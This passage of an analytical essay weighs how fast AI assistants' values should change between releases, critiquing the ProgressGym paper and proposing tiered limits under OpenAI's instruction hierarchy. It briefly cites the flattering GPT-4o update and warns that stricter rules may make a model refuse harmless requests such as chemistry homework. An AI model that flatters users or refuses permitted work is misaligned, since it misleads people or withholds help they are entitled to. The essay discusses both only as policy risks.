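Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. Their historical models reflected real trends in values only to a limited extent, and the texts were almost entirely in English. The main results also don't include a model that never changes, so they don't show how much following changes in values helped. The paper describes its forecasts as first- and second-order polynomials, but its printed formula would make the first-order forecast repeat the latest choices. That would make it identical to the lifelong algorithm, and the large RLHF differences between the two would be noise.

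The scoring also builds in a moral judgement. Qiu and colleagues tried not to assume a direction of moral progress, but two of the three tasks reward closeness to the values of later centuries. A method would therefore gain points for correctly predicting a moral decline. A forecast of future values also fails the tests of procedure and representation, because nobody has yet expressed those values or authorised anyone to act on them. Developers could use such forecasts to prepare tests for possible changes without training the model to adopt them.

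### Do limits entrench the first values?

Qiu and colleagues developed *ProgressGym* because they worry that AI systems trained on today's preferences will reinforce today's moral blind spots and could hold back progress like the abolition of slavery. Limiting change makes this worse, because a few developers and annotators choose the starting values and everyone who comes later has to work against them.

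Defenders of a limit can reply that a cap on the rate of change gives the people who set the starting values a temporary advantage but doesn't let them block change permanently. If a company updates its assistant four times a year and lets any behaviour move by at most two percentage points each time, a shift of 40 points takes five years.

This reply doesn't work for every kind of limit. If each release has to stay within five points of a fixed reference policy, the model can never shift by 40 points, however long the public wants it to. Whoever can replace the reference then has the power to allow such a shift. A company could reduce this problem by giving the reference an expiry date and having a representative panel review its replacement.

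The reply also assumes that people will still want the change after the delay. If the assistant's influence keeps people attached to their old views, as in the lock-in hypothesis, support for the change may fade before the model has changed much.

Delay can also do harm that later correction cannot undo. Suppose an assistant recommends a drug in 95% of its answers to pregnant women, and doctors discover that the drug harms the baby. If the recommendation rate can fall by only two percentage points per quarter, the recommendation takes 12 years to disappear. If 1,000 pregnant women ask each quarter, about 22,000 get the dangerous advice after the first update.

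A developer could exempt factual corrections from the limit, but the limit would still delay corrections to the model's values. Suppose an assistant discourages people with learning disabilities from living independently because its first annotators thought this was best, and most people now think it is wrong. If the limit delays a better answer by five years, someone who needs encouragement this year is no better off than if the assistant never changed.

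Whether to wait depends on which mistake would be worse. Let p be the probability that a proposed change is right, h the harm from delaying it if it is right, and w the harm from adopting it at once if it is wrong. Immediate adoption does less expected harm if

p > w / (h + w)

If making a wrong change would do ten times as much harm as delaying a right one, the developer should be at least 91% sure the change is right before acting at once. If the delay would do ten times as much harm, 9% is enough. The people who suffer from the delay may weigh the two harms very differently from the developer, so the developer shouldn't estimate their ratio alone.

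Sometimes a developer can stop the harm without deciding what should replace the old behaviour. The assistant could immediately stop recommending the drug and refer women to a doctor while experts work out new advice. This works less well for the person who wants to live independently, because withdrawing advice leaves them without help.

### Tighter limits for safety, looser limits for style

A uniform limit is easy to explain and leaves less room for argument about exceptions, but it can be too strict for some behaviours and too loose for others. With quarterly updates and a limit of two percentage points per update, a 40-point change in how often the assistant gives short answers takes five years, even though making the change all at once would harm hardly anyone. The same limit allows refusals of dangerous requests to fall from 99% to 97% in one update, which triples the number of dangerous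 answers.

Under OpenAI's hierarchy, users and developers cannot override hard rules, which mostly prohibit serious harm. They can override defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity only with explicit instructions, while tone and format can adapt to context. The hierarchy governs changes within a conversation, but a developer could also use it to limit changes between releases, with the tightest limits on hard rules and the loosest on tone and format. Collecting judgements about different qualities separately, as Coyne recommends, would make this easier because each kind of feedback could have its own limit.

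For safety rules, the limit should also depend on the direction of change. Weakening a rule against helping with weapons could cause irreversible harm, so it should require strong evidence and small steps. Strengthening the rule after an incident may be urgent, but it still needs some limit because a stricter model may refuse harmless requests, such as a chemistry student's homework questions.

Deciding what counts as style is the hardest part. The October revision removed sections that told the model to love humanity and to be curious. OpenAI described this as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. The flattering GPT-4o update raises the same problem, because the testers' doubts were mainly about its tone. A loose limit on style could have allowed that update. The developer should therefore test every style change for effects on honesty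 and safety, and apply the tighter limit to any change that has them.

A developer can also loosen a limit by moving a rule to a lower level. In October, OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level, which nobody can override, to one that users can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Even so, such a move should have to meet the standard for changing rules at the original level. Otherwise a developer could weaken any safety rule by reclassifying it as a default and then editing it under the looser limit.
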